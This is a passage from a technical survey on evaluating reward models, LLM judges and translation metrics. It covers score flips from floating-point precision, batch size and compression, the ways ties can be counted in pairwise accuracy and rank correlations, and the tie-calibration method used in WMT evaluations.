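If a reward model has no sigmoid, the evaluator has to convert to FP32 one step earlier, before the last layer multiplies an internal vector by a set of weights to produce the score. Both the vector and the weights need converting. Converting the finished BF16 score preserves its ties, because FP32 can represent every BF16 number exactly. The same repair reduced the range to zero for the two embedding models, whose final step is also a multiplication. Felicio's study used a 32-bit last layer for the same purpose. In BF16,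 the logits for the next token could only take values spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, and the top two tokens tied exactly in 0.15% to 6.21% of steps, depending on the model and text.

### Flips from hardware and batch size

A model with fixed weights can give the same input different scores in different runs, because the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds to 1, and so does adding 0.0027 to that result. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

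A GPU divides long sums among parallel threads, and the division can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Yuan and colleagues ran four language models under 12 combinations of these settings, always choosing the most probable next token. On AIME'24, a set of math competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the settings of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. On the larger MATH500 set, the figures were 1.04, 1.12 and 0.12.

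These models wrote long answers, in which one changed token can alter everything that follows. The same can happen when an LLM judge reasons before giving its verdict. A reward model computes its score in a single pass, so the spread on AIME'24 is weak evidence of how often it would flip the ranking of a pair.

In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the rounding error in 16-bit inference to storing intermediate results. The main GPU routines calculate largely in FP32 but round their output to 16 bits before passing it on, and the errors grow from layer to layer. On multiple-choice medical questions, answers rarely flipped while the accumulated error was small, but the flip rate rose sharply once the error exceeded typical margins. Even 1% of the mean squared error accumulated in BF16 was above that threshold, so computing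 one or two of the worst layers at higher precision was not enough. Converting only the final step to FP32 can therefore remove spurious ties but cannot undo flips caused by errors in earlier layers.

Running the whole model in FP32 removes nearly all ties and flips caused by computer arithmetic. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) reran Laya, a 421-million-parameter classifier, in FP32 with batch sizes of 1, 4 and 64 and with the rows reversed, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter language model in strict FP32 on three GPUs, compared it with a 64-bit reference, and found no changes in 204,204 decisions.

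The word "strict" matters because many GPU programs use TF32 when the user asks for FP32. TF32 stores numbers in 32 bits but rounds the inputs to matrix multiplications to 10 fraction bits. TensorFlow and ONNX Runtime turn it on by default on recent NVIDIA GPUs. TF32 changed 41 of the same model's decisions on an H100 and 39 on an RTX 4090. Only 38% of the records that flipped on at least one GPU flipped on both, so a flip found on one machine may not be reproducible on another.

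Full FP32 can be slow for models that generate text. Zhu and colleagues report that each token takes 4.2 to 13.1 times as long, and that their own partial method adds 70 to 120% to the time.

### Flips after compression and conversion

Compression introduces larger errors because it stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate values, with fewer bits. Developers usually check that accuracy has stayed the same, but individual answers can change even when it has. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six compression schemes for language models on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would add 20 to 40%.

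Dutta and colleagues traced the cancellation to the margin between the two most probable options. In Llama2-70b on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this margin averaged 0.758 for correct answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. A 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Only some of the changed wrong answers became correct, but wrong answers changed often enough that these gains roughly offset the losses.

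Later studies measured more precisely where the flips occur. Khan and Tiwari compared Laya's decisions before and after compression on synthetic questions like those in its training data and on 800 questions from public benchmarks that were unlike anything in that data.

| Change to Laya | Familiar questions flipped | Public benchmark questions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Weights in 8 bits | 0.5% | 3.4% |
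| Weights in 6 bits | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Weights in 4 bits | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Top six layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |

The margin is the difference in log-probability between the top two options. Its median was 5.7 on the familiar questions, where 4% of margins were below 1, and 0.7 on the others, where 59% were. The same compression therefore flips more decisions when more margins are near zero, as the gross-flip formula in the previous section predicts. Of the 171 public questions that flipped with 4-bit weights, 52 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

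Khan and Tiwari used AUROC to measure how well the original margin identifies the flips. AUROC is the chance that a random flipped item has a smaller margin than a random unflipped one, so a value of 0.5 means the margin gives no information. On the synthetic questions, AUROC was 0.99 with 8-bit weights, 0.91 with 4-bit weights and 0.78 with 3-bit weights.

Predicting how many items flip is harder. A straight line fitted to the margins before and after compression predicted flip rates to within 1.3 percentage points for rounded weights. But for Laya with eight layers deleted, it predicted 11.6% when the true rate was 2.4%. Deleting those layers shrank the margins to about a tenth of their size but left most of their signs unchanged. The original margin still identified the flipped items well, with an AUROC of 0.91.

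The same difference between rounding and deletion appears when the share of flipped tokens is compared with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Felicio found that the share of flipped tokens was close to the average total variation in 802 altered copies of 19 language models, with a median ratio of flips to total variation of 1.05. The ratio was somewhat lower on code for two models tested later. Khan and Tiwari found a ratio of 0.92 for rounded weights on familiar questions, but only 0.07 for deleted layers.

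*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) studied software that converts models to run on phones and servers. Five models classified 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences, and none of the 34 strict FP32 conversions changed a decision. Four 8-bit conversions of image models kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original but flipped 2.42% to 4.07% of decisions. The conversion with the most flips, of ResNet 50, corrected 102 errors and introduced 114.

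The 8-bit recipes set their scales from a sample of inputs. Repeating the conversion with another sample of 256 inputs gave a model that disagreed with the first on 3.44% of images, so much of the 4.07% may depend on which sample was used.

On ResNet 50, the original margin identified the flips with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.97. Rane had predicted at least 0.85 for every 8-bit conversion of an image model, but the prediction failed on MobileNetV3 (0.68 to 0.92) and EfficientNet (0.63 to 0.84). The 8-bit conversions of these two models flipped between 10% and 98% of decisions and lost 2.6 to 84 points of accuracy. Conversions that damaging also flip decisions with large original margins.

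Zhang and Chu saw a similar limit when they compared scores with a fixed threshold. With their smaller language model, every TF32 flip was within 0.082 of the threshold on the logit scale. FP8, an 8-bit format, flipped up to 4.1% of the decisions in one dataset, including some as far as 8.36 from the threshold. Checking only scores near the threshold would find all the TF32 flips but miss some of the FP8 flips.

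A small set of close items can still help detect whether a conversion causes flips. Before any conversion, Rane selected the 200 inputs with the smallest margins from a separate pool of 2,000. At least one of the 200 flipped in each of the 40 image-model versions that flipped 0.5% or more of the full test set, and none flipped in the exact FP32 conversions. One 8-bit version of ResNet 50 flipped 51 of these 200 inputs, compared with 10 of 200 random ones.

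### What carries over to pairs

Most of these studies concern classification, multiple-choice questions or next-token choice, so their flip rates do not directly predict how many reward-model pairs will flip. In all of these settings, however, a flip occurs only when the error changes the sign of the margin.

The results apply most directly to an LLM judge that answers A or B, because it chooses between them in one pass. A reward model scores the two responses in separate passes, as the rerankers did with documents, so each score has its own error. Those errors may cancel less than the errors in the judge's logits for A and B, which are computed from the same internal vector.

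Errors that shift both scores in a pair equally don't change their order, though they can change decisions based on a fixed threshold. With FP8, Zhang and Chu's larger model selected 54% of people in an employment dataset instead of 45%, mainly because scores rose relative to the threshold.

A pair has only two possible orders, so a wrong pair that flips always becomes right. On a four-option exam, a wrong answer that changes often stays wrong. Gains and losses can therefore cancel more easily in pairwise accuracy than in exam accuracy.

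### A procedure for checking a scorer

1. **Rescore in FP32.** Run the whole model in FP32 with TF32 turned off, and keep the original scores for comparison. Check the settings while the program runs, since the serving software vLLM, for example, loads an FP32 model in FP16 by default. If the full set would take too long, rescore the pairs with the smallest margins and a random sample of the rest. Flips in the random sample at large margins mean that the errors are too big for this shortcut. Where FP32 is impossible, convert the inputs to the final scoring step, which will remove many ties but leave earlier errors in place.

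2. **Repeat with a second batch size.** Do this at both precisions, for instance with batches of 1 and 16. In BF16, the share of pairs that flip between the two runs measures the instability of the ordinary setup. In FP32, there should be almost none. If many pairs flip, a fault in the handling of padding (the blank tokens that make inputs in a batch equally long) is a more likely cause than rounding.

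3. **Count ties and flips separately.** For each pair, record whether the original and FP32 scores give the right order, the wrong order or a tie. A pair that ties only in the original scores is a spurious tie. Report the number of pairs that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as well as the accuracy at each precision. Finding no flips in 2,000 pairs still leaves room for a true rate of up to about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

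4. **Shuffle the order of the items.** Randomly swap the two responses in each pair, change the order of the rows, and recompute the accuracy from the saved scores several times. A reward model's accuracy can change here only through the way the software breaks ties. For an LLM judge that sees both responses at once, shuffle only the saved results, because showing it the responses in a new order would also test its preference for a position.

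## Choosing how exact ties are counted

Higher precision removes the ties that rounding creates, but a judge that scores in whole numbers will still tie many pairs. The evaluator has to decide how much credit to give each tie. Suppose a scorer rates 1,000 pairs of responses, and the reference labels mark one response in each pair as better. The scorer orders 300 pairs correctly and 100 wrongly, and ties the other 600.

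| Rule for ties | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 300 / 400 | 75% |
| Give half credit | (300 + 300) / 1,000 | 60% |
| Count them as errors | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |

If t is the share of tied pairs and a is the accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy is a when ties are dropped, (1 − t)·a + t/2 when they get half credit, and (1 − t)·a when they count as errors. The three results are equal when t is zero and differ more as t grows. For example, a scorer that ties 60% of pairs and gets 75% of the rest right has an accuracy of 75%, 60% or 30%, depending on the rule. A second scorer that never ties and gets 62% of pairs right would be 13 points behind the first if ties were dropped, 2 points ahead with half credit, and 32 points ahead if ties were errors.

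Half credit gives the accuracy expected from breaking each tie with a coin toss. Calculating this average directly is better than tossing the coins, because with 600 tosses the result varies by about 1.2 points from one repetition to the next. Half credit also uses every pair. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is 0.9 points for the 60% and 2.2 points for the 75%, which is based on only 400 pairs.

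### Half credit and errors in recent papers

*IRPM* gives half credit for a tie. On PPE Preference, a set of 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers, its 32-billion-parameter model tied on 11.3% of pairs when it scored each response once and on 0.89% when it averaged eight scores per response. Readers can calculate the accuracy under the other rules from the published accuracies and tie rates.

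| Rule for ties | One score | Mean of eight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 66.1% | 66.2% | 0.1 points |
| Half credit (as published) | 64.3% | 66.1% | 1.8 points |
| Count them as errors | 58.7% | 65.7% | 7.0 points |

Averaging broke ties on 10.4% of the pairs and raised the share ordered correctly by 7.0 points. On balance, about two thirds of those pairs were ordered correctly, which is close to the accuracy on the other pairs, so the gain almost disappears when ties are dropped.

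Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, count ties as errors so as not to reward judges that fail to tell responses apart. Their judges gave each of four responses a whole number from 1 to 10, on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2. An example counted as correct only if the right response had the highest score outright. They tried averaging eight scores per response, and adding a sentence to the prompt about what matters in that type of task. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The wrong share is what remains after subtracting the correct and tied shares, assuming a tie means that no single response had the highest score.

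| Setup | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 90.1% |
| One score, extra sentence | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% | 90.4% |
| Mean of eight | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 85.3% |
| Mean of eight, extra sentence | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 86.4% |

Averaging raised accuracy by 9.8 points under the researchers' rule for counting ties, but it would have lowered it by 4.8 points if they had dropped ties. The examples on which averaging broke the judge's ties were harder than the rest.

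With four responses, the equivalent of half credit is to give 1/m when the right response is one of m tied for the top score, and zero when it does not have the top score. If every tie were between the right response and one other, this rule would give 81.9% for one score and 83.8% for the mean of eight, a gain of only 1.9 points. Other kinds of ties would receive less credit, so the exact gain depends on which responses tied.

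### Rank correlations with ties

Statisticians met the same problem in rank correlation. When the reference can also contain ties, there are five kinds of pair:

- C pairs are concordant.
- D pairs are discordant.
- R pairs are tied only in the reference.
- S pairs are tied only in the scorer's scores.
- B pairs are tied in both.

The total N is C + D + R + S + B. The main coefficients all have C − D as the numerator but use different denominators. The last column gives their values for the 1,000 pairs above, where C = 300, D = 100, S = 600, and R and B are zero.

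| Coefficient | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-a | (C − D) / N | 0.20 |
| Kendall's tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + R)(C + D + S)) | 0.32 |
| Goodman–Kruskal gamma | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.50 |
| Somers' D, given the reference | (C − D) / (C + D + S) | 0.20 |

**Tau-a** is the tau used in the first section. It cannot reach 1 if either the scores or the reference contains ties, even when the scorer reproduces the reference exactly.

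**Tau-b** corrects for this. Its denominator is the geometric mean of the number of pairs the scorer separates and the number the reference separates. It equals 1 when the scorer and the reference tie the same pairs and order all other pairs the same way. It suits two scales with about the same number of levels.

A scorer with many levels cannot reach 1 against a reference with only a few. If the reference labels half of a large set of responses as passes and the scorer gives every pass a higher score than every fail, with no ties, tau-b is only 0.71. **Tau-c**, also called Stuart's tau-c, adjusts for scales of different lengths:

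tau-c = 2k·(C − D) / (n²·(k − 1)),

where n is the number of items and k is the number of distinct values on the shorter scale. In the pass-or-fail example, tau-c is 1.

**Gamma** leaves out every pair that is tied in either the scores or the reference ranking. It reflects how often the scorer orders the remaining pairs correctly, and it can be high even if the scorer separates very few pairs.

**Somers' D** is asymmetric. *On the central role of Somers' D* defines it, like tau-a, as the chance of a concordant pair minus the chance of a discordant one, but only among pairs that are not tied on one chosen variable. An evaluator would normally choose the reference, which excludes pairs tied in the reference and keeps pairs tied only in the scores in the denominator. Choosing the scorer instead replaces S with R in the formula. When both versions are positive, tau-b is their geometric mean.

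The three accuracies in the opening example correspond to coefficients in this family. When the reference has no ties, or the evaluator removes them,

accuracy without ties = (1 + gamma) / 2,

accuracy with half credit = (1 + Somers' D) / 2.

Counting ties as errors corresponds to (C − D − S) / (C + D + S), a coefficient from machine translation. In the example it equals −0.40, which converts to an accuracy of (1 − 0.40)/2 = 30%, the same as before.

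The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation metrics every year, has used each of these rules. According to Deutsch and colleagues, it counted metric ties as errors in 2010–2012 and 2017–2020, dropped them in 2013, and gave them the equivalent of half credit in 2014–2016. It switched to tau-b in 2021. A metric's correlations may therefore differ between years because the formula changed.

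Gamma, tau-b, tau-c and Somers' D all measure association between ordered categories, and switching from one to another does not change the evidence that an association exists. According to *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for SAS statistical software, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error is the same for all four in the test of whether the association is zero. A gamma of 0.50 looks much stronger than a Somers' D of 0.20, but on the same data both give the same test result.

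### Half credit in the Mann–Whitney statistic

Some references only divide responses into two groups, such as correct and incorrect answers. The Mann–Whitney statistic U compares every item in the first group with every item in the second, adding 1 when the first group's item scores higher and 0.5 when the two tie. Dividing U by the number of comparisons gives the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one, plus half the chance that they tie.

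Suppose three correct answers score 9, 7 and 7, and two incorrect answers score 7 and 4. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six comparisons and ties in the other two. Counting each tie as half a win makes U equal to 5, so the result is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Pairwise accuracy with half credit for ties equals the area under the ROC curve (the AUROC of the previous section). The curve plots the share of correct answers above a threshold against the share of incorrect answers above it, as the threshold falls. In the example, lowering the threshold past 9 adds one correct answer, so the curve rises to 1/3. Lowering it past 7 adds two correct answers and one incorrect one at once. Joining the points before and after this step with a straight line cuts the rectangle for the two tied comparisons in half, which gives each tie half credit. The area is again 5/6.

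For two groups, the slides for *On the central role of Somers' D* give D as the chance that an item from one group scores higher than an item from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. This equals 2 × AUROC − 1, or 0.67 in the example.

Ties also reduce the variance of U. If there is no real difference between the groups, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes with n = n₁ + n₂, then

variance of U = (n₁·n₂ / 12) · [(n + 1) − Σ(tₖ³ − tₖ) / (n(n − 1))].

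Here tₖ is the number of items that share the k-th score, and the sum runs over all the scores. A score held by only one item has tₖ = 1 and adds nothing. Because tₖ is cubed, one large block of ties adds far more than many small ones.

With 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the correction subtracts only 1 from the 101 in the brackets if the scorer uses ten values equally often. If the scorer gives 60 answers the same score and the other 40 unique scores, the correction subtracts 21.8 and the standard deviation of U falls from 145 to 128, so leaving it out makes the test too cautious. At an AUROC of 0.61, U is 275 above its expected value of 1,250. The test statistic is then 1.90 without the correction and 2.14 with it, so the result passes the usual threshold of 1.96 only with the correction.

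This variance is for testing whether two independent groups differ at all. It cannot be used to calculate a confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.61, and it does not apply to preference data where each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. Tests for such matched pairs, including the sign test, treat ties differently, as a later section explains.

### When the reference has ties too

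The rules so far give a scorer no direct credit for tying two items that the reference also ties. This matters little for datasets with a forced choice, but reference ties are common in translation. The table shows the share of pairs with equal scores that Deutsch and colleagues found for each language pair in the 2022 WMT data.

| Languages | Human reference | Human reference, both error-free | Metric-X | COMET-22 | MaTESe | GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | GEMBA with GPT-4 |
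|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 53% | 40% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 71.9% | 60.3% | 69.6% |
| Chinese to English | 42% | 32% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 39.6% | 56.6% | 46.9% |
| English to Russian | 44% | 29% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 80.8% | 50.9% | 60.1% |

Metric-X and COMET-22 are the continuous metrics from the first section, and GEMBA prompts a language model. MaTESe marks errors in the translation and adds up their severity.

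Deutsch and colleagues illustrate what existing coefficients miss with six items whose reference scores are [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2]. A coarse scorer gives [0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1]. It swaps the last two items but gets the other 14 of the 15 pairs right, including the six ties among the first four items. A fine scorer gives [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. It orders all nine untied pairs correctly but gets the six tied pairs wrong because it gives the first four items different scores.

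For the coarse scorer, C = 8, D = 1 and B = 6. For the fine scorer, C = 9 and R = 6. The last column shows a scorer that copies the reference.

| Measure | Coarse | Fine | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Tau-c | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gamma, Somers' D and the WMT variants of 2010–2020 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with credit for ties | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

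(The paper's values for tau-c are half as large because its formula omits the factor of 2. This does not affect the comparison.)

Most of the coefficients prefer the fine scorer and cannot tell it from a perfect one. Tau-b does recognise the perfect scorer, but it rates the coarse and fine scorers almost equally. The last row is the measure that Deutsch and colleagues propose:

accuracy with credit for ties = (C + B) / N.

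One method treats each pair as a choice among three answers: the first item is better, the second is better, or they are equal. A tie in the scores counts as correct only if the reference also has a tie.

Whether the fine scorer's low result is fair depends on why the reference ratings are tied. If all four items are flawless translations, the scorer's distinctions are spurious. If they have the same rating only because the rating scale is coarse, some of the distinctions may be real. The early WMT organisers left out human ties partly to avoid penalising a metric for small differences between such items. Deutsch and colleagues trust the newer ties more because expert translators now mark individual errors, whereas crowd workers used to give overall ratings. But ties between translations with errors are still weaker evidence of equal quality than ties between flawless ones.

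When accuracy gives credit for ties, a scorer that ties every pair gets 53.4% on the English–German data because it matches all the reference ties. A scorer that never ties can get at most about 47%, even if it orders all the other pairs correctly. To compare continuous metrics fairly, Deutsch and colleagues turn small score differences into ties, a step called tie calibration (see the next section). After this step, the best metric reached 60.5%, only 7 points above the scorer that ties every pair, so such results should be reported with that baseline.

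Separate figures for ties and orderings make the result easier to interpret. Deutsch and colleagues define four:

- **Tie precision**, B / (B + S), is the share of the scorer's ties that the reference shares.
- **Tie recall**, B / (B + R), is the share of the reference's ties that the scorer finds.
- **Ranking precision**, C / (C + D + R), is the share of the scorer's orderings that are right.
- **Ranking recall**, C / (C + D + S), is the share of the reference's orderings that the scorer reproduces.

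The fine scorer has a ranking recall of 100%, a ranking precision of 60% and a tie recall of zero. Ranking recall is the same as accuracy with ties counted as errors.

### Gaining by making ties

A scorer can raise its accuracy under the drop rule by tying difficult pairs. The wide scorer from the second section has normally distributed margins with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and an accuracy of 84.1%. If it reported a tie whenever the margin was between −0.5 and 0.5, it would tie 24.2% of the pairs. Accuracy on the remaining pairs would be 91.2%, although its ranking had not improved. Its accuracy would fall to 81.2% if ties received half credit, and to 69.1% if they counted as errors.

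The same thing can happen to whole groups of items when an evaluator averages correlations. WMT's usual method calculates a correlation among the translations of each sentence and then averages over sentences. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b is undefined because it divides zero by zero. In practice, evaluators leave that sentence out of the average. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.8 on one sentence and −0.2 on another, for an average of 0.3. Its average would rise to 0.8 if it gave all translations of the second sentence the same score.

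Deutsch and colleagues showed that this works on real data by sorting Metric-X's scores into equal-width buckets and using the bucket number as the new score. With few buckets, many sentences dropped out of the average tau-b, which rose by a large margin.

The problem also affected the 2022 comparison, though nobody tried to exploit it. On English to German, MaTESe had an average tau-b of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296.

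Setting undefined correlations to zero would keep every sentence in the average, but it would penalise a metric for tying translations that the human reference also ties. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are also undefined when scores are constant. Accuracy with half credit or with credit for ties always has a value, so a metric can't remove a sentence from the average by giving all its translations the same score.

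### Gaining by breaking ties at random

Counting ties as errors creates the opposite incentive, to break ties even at random, because a random guess is right about half the time. A scorer can break all its ties by adding a tiny random number to each score. In the opening example, this would raise the expected accuracy from 30% to 60%, and the corresponding coefficient from −0.40 to 0.20. In general, the expected coefficient rises by S / (C + D + S), the scorer's tie rate among the pairs that the reference orders.

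For MaTESe on English to German, random tie-breaking raised the coefficient from −0.459 to about 0.15, which would have moved the metric from 16th to about 11th of 18. GEMBA with GPT-3.5 rose from −0.344 to about 0.15. COMET-22, which rarely produces ties, gained only about 0.005.

The ranks of these metrics show how much depends on the rule. The last column uses accuracy with credit for ties, after tie calibration.

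| Metric | Rank by tau-b | Rank with ties as errors | Rank with credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| MaTESe | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | 8 | 14 | 15 |

Deutsch and colleagues argue that giving credit for ties does not systematically favor or penalize them, because breaking a tie may undo a correct answer and creating one may undo a correct ordering. They acknowledge that they know of no way to prove their method is fairer. The method still leaves some incentive to choose ties strategically, as a comparison of expected credit shows. Let p be the chance that the scorer orders a given pair correctly and q the chance that the reference ties it.

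| Rule | When a tie raises the expected result |
|---|---|
| Ties are errors | never |
| Half credit, no reference ties | when p is below one half |
| Ties dropped | when p is below the accuracy on the other untied pairs |
| Credit for matching ties | when q is greater than p |

When ties earn half credit, a scorer can't raise its expected accuracy by tying a pair if its preference is better than a coin toss. When ties earn credit for matching ties in the reference, the best answer is the one most likely to agree with the reference. This is reasonable if the reference ties are meaningful, but on a test set with many ties, a scorer can do fairly well by tying uncertain pairs.

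### Matching the rule to the use

**Choosing between responses.** Half credit suits a reward model or judge that must select a response and breaks ties at random. With more than two candidates, the credit is 1/m. If the system breaks ties another way, such as by taking the shorter response, the evaluator should apply that method and measure the result.

Counting ties as errors makes sense when a tie is as bad as a wrong answer, for example when a test checks whether a judge can detect a known fault. The evaluator should then also report accuracy with half credit for ties, so that a scorer can't appear better just by breaking ties at random.

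**Allowing abstention.** If tied pairs go to a human reviewer, accuracy on the untied pairs is useful as long as the tie rate is reported with it. A fair description of the opening example is "75% correct on the 40% of pairs that were not tied." Two scorers can be compared this way only if their tie rates are similar or their accuracy is measured on the same untied pairs, because the scorer with more ties may have been tested only on the easy pairs.

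Accuracy with credit for ties measures whether a scorer detects equal quality, so it suits a reference whose ties are reliable, such as those between error-free translations. If the reference ties come from a coarse rating scale, it is safer to remove those pairs and give half credit for any remaining pairs the scorer ties, which is equivalent to using Somers' D.

If the reference only separates good items from bad ones, the area under the ROC curve already gives tied pairs half credit. Tau-b is better reserved for comparing two scales of similar length, and only on groups where it is defined for every scorer being compared.

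Publishing the five counts C, D, R, S and B lets readers recalculate the accuracy under any of these rules. If the accuracy is averaged over prompts, readers need the counts for each prompt.

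## Deciding how small a difference counts as a tie

A continuous scorer needs a tie threshold, ε, to earn credit for ties. Two items count as tied when their scores differ by ε or less. Accuracy then depends on ε, so the evaluator needs a defensible way to choose it.

### Tie calibration step by step

In tie calibration, Deutsch and colleagues search for the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. The algorithm sorts the pairs by the size of their score difference. It starts with a threshold of zero, then raises it to each observed difference in turn and recomputes the accuracy. Values in between don't need testing, because they tie the same pairs as the observed difference just below them.

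In this invented example, five translations of one sentence have human scores from which each error subtracts points, so 0 means no errors.

| Translation | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 0.90 |
| W | 0 | 0.86 |
| X | 0 | 0.79 |
| Y | −5 | 0.74 |
| Z | −1 | 0.40 |

With no threshold, the metric gets 6 of the 10 pairs right. It misses the three reference ties among V, W and X, and it wrongly ranks Y above Z.

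| Threshold | Pair that becomes a tie | Reference | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | 6 |
| 0.04 | V, W | tied | 7 |
| 0.05 | X, Y | X better | 6 |
| 0.07 | W, X | tied | 7 |
| 0.11 | V, X | tied | 8 |
| 0.12 | W, Y | W better | 7 |
| 0.16 | V, Y | V better | 6 |
| 0.34 | Y, Z | Z better | 6 |
| 0.39 | X, Z | X better | 5 |
| 0.46 | W, Z | W better | 4 |
| 0.50 | V, Z | V better | 3 |

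The best threshold is 0.11, which raises the accuracy from 60% to 80%. With it, the metric gets the three ties right but no longer orders X and Y correctly. Tying Y and Z doesn't affect the accuracy, since the metric already had that pair wrong.

For WMT data, the algorithm compares only translations of the same sentence but picks one threshold per metric for the whole test set. Searching a random sample of the pairs saves time and introduces little error. With 10% of the pairs, Deutsch and colleagues found errors of at most 0.0025 in the threshold and 0.004 percentage points in the accuracy over 30 repetitions.

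### What calibration did to the 2022 results

The table shows some of their results for English to German. Each threshold is on the metric's own scale.

| Metric | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.325 | 0.605 | 0.04 |
| COMET-22 | 0.325 | 0.594 | 0.11 |
| MaTESe | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 0.567 | 0.573 | 4 |
| GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | 0.509 | 0.545 | 15 |
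| REUSE | 0.319 | 0.534 | 0.47 |
| Always a tie | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0 |

Calibration moved Metric-X from far behind MaTESe to first place. MaTESe gained nothing because it already tied 72% of pairs, more than the reference did, and calibration can only add ties.

A calibrated metric's accuracy can't fall below the share of pairs tied in the reference, because the search can always choose a threshold that ties every pair. For example, REUSE had a negative tau-b, meaning it ordered more pairs wrongly than correctly, but it scored the same as a scorer that always predicts a tie.

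More ties in the reference raise the floor and narrow the range in which metrics can differ. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports calibrated accuracies for 26 metrics on English-to-Spanish translation, where many translations had perfect human scores. The accuracies ranged from 68.0% to 68.9%.

### Why a threshold may not suit other data

To test whether a tie threshold carries over from one year's data to another's, Deutsch and colleagues calibrated one for the metric BLEURT-20 on WMT data from 2021 and another on data from 2022, then applied each to the other year. For English to German, the two thresholds differed by 0.03, and using the other year's threshold changed the accuracy by about 2% of its value. For Chinese to English, the 2021 threshold was close to zero, and neither threshold worked well on the other year's data. The researchers suspect this was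 because the share of tied pairs rose from 23% to 41%.

The previous section's rule for when to predict a tie supports that explanation. If two scores are so close that their order is random, the scorer orders the pair correctly with probability (1 − q)/2, where q is the chance of a reference tie. Predicting a tie is correct with probability q, so it is the better answer only when q is above one third. The overall share of ties was below one third in 2021 and above it in 2022, although the share may have been higher among the closest pairs in both years.

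The best threshold can also change within one dataset, depending on which translations are compared. When Deutsch and colleagues compared all English–German translations with each other, instead of only translations of the same sentence, the share of human ties fell from 53% to 34%. The best threshold fell for 11 of the 17 metrics, stayed the same for four and rose for two. For GEMBA with GPT-3.5 it dropped from 15 to 5, though the scores had not changed. An evaluator who wants to reuse a threshold should therefore check it on a labelled sample of the new data.

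### The dispute over fitting to the test set

Tie calibration chooses the threshold using the test set's human labels, then scores the metric on those same labels. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) recommends against using the same labels for both steps, and also concludes that WMT's evaluation favours continuous metrics.

With hundreds of thousands of pairs, chance overfitting is a minor concern, since fitting the threshold to a tenth of the data gives almost the same result. It matters more on a small test set, such as the ten pairs above. The advantage to continuous metrics doesn't shrink with more data, because the search can choose from thousands of tie rates for a continuous metric but only a few for a coarse one, all at least as high as the coarse metric's original rate. Calibrating on separate data would prevent the threshold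 from being fitted to the test set's share of ties, but there would still be more thresholds to choose from for a continuous metric.

When Deutsch and colleagues introduced the method, they defended fitting the threshold on the test set. They treat the threshold as a hidden quantity that must be estimated before metrics with different tie rates can be compared, and they note that speech translation evaluations have also optimised a step on the test data. This defence is reasonable when the goal is to rank metrics, but the resulting accuracy overestimates what a user can expect without labels for setting the threshold.

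WMT used calibrated accuracy for individual segments in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models ranked whole systems well, but that baseline metrics with access to a reference translation beat them on individual segments. If calibration favours continuous metrics, some of the gap on segments may come from the language models' coarse scores rather than worse judgment.

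### A measure without a threshold

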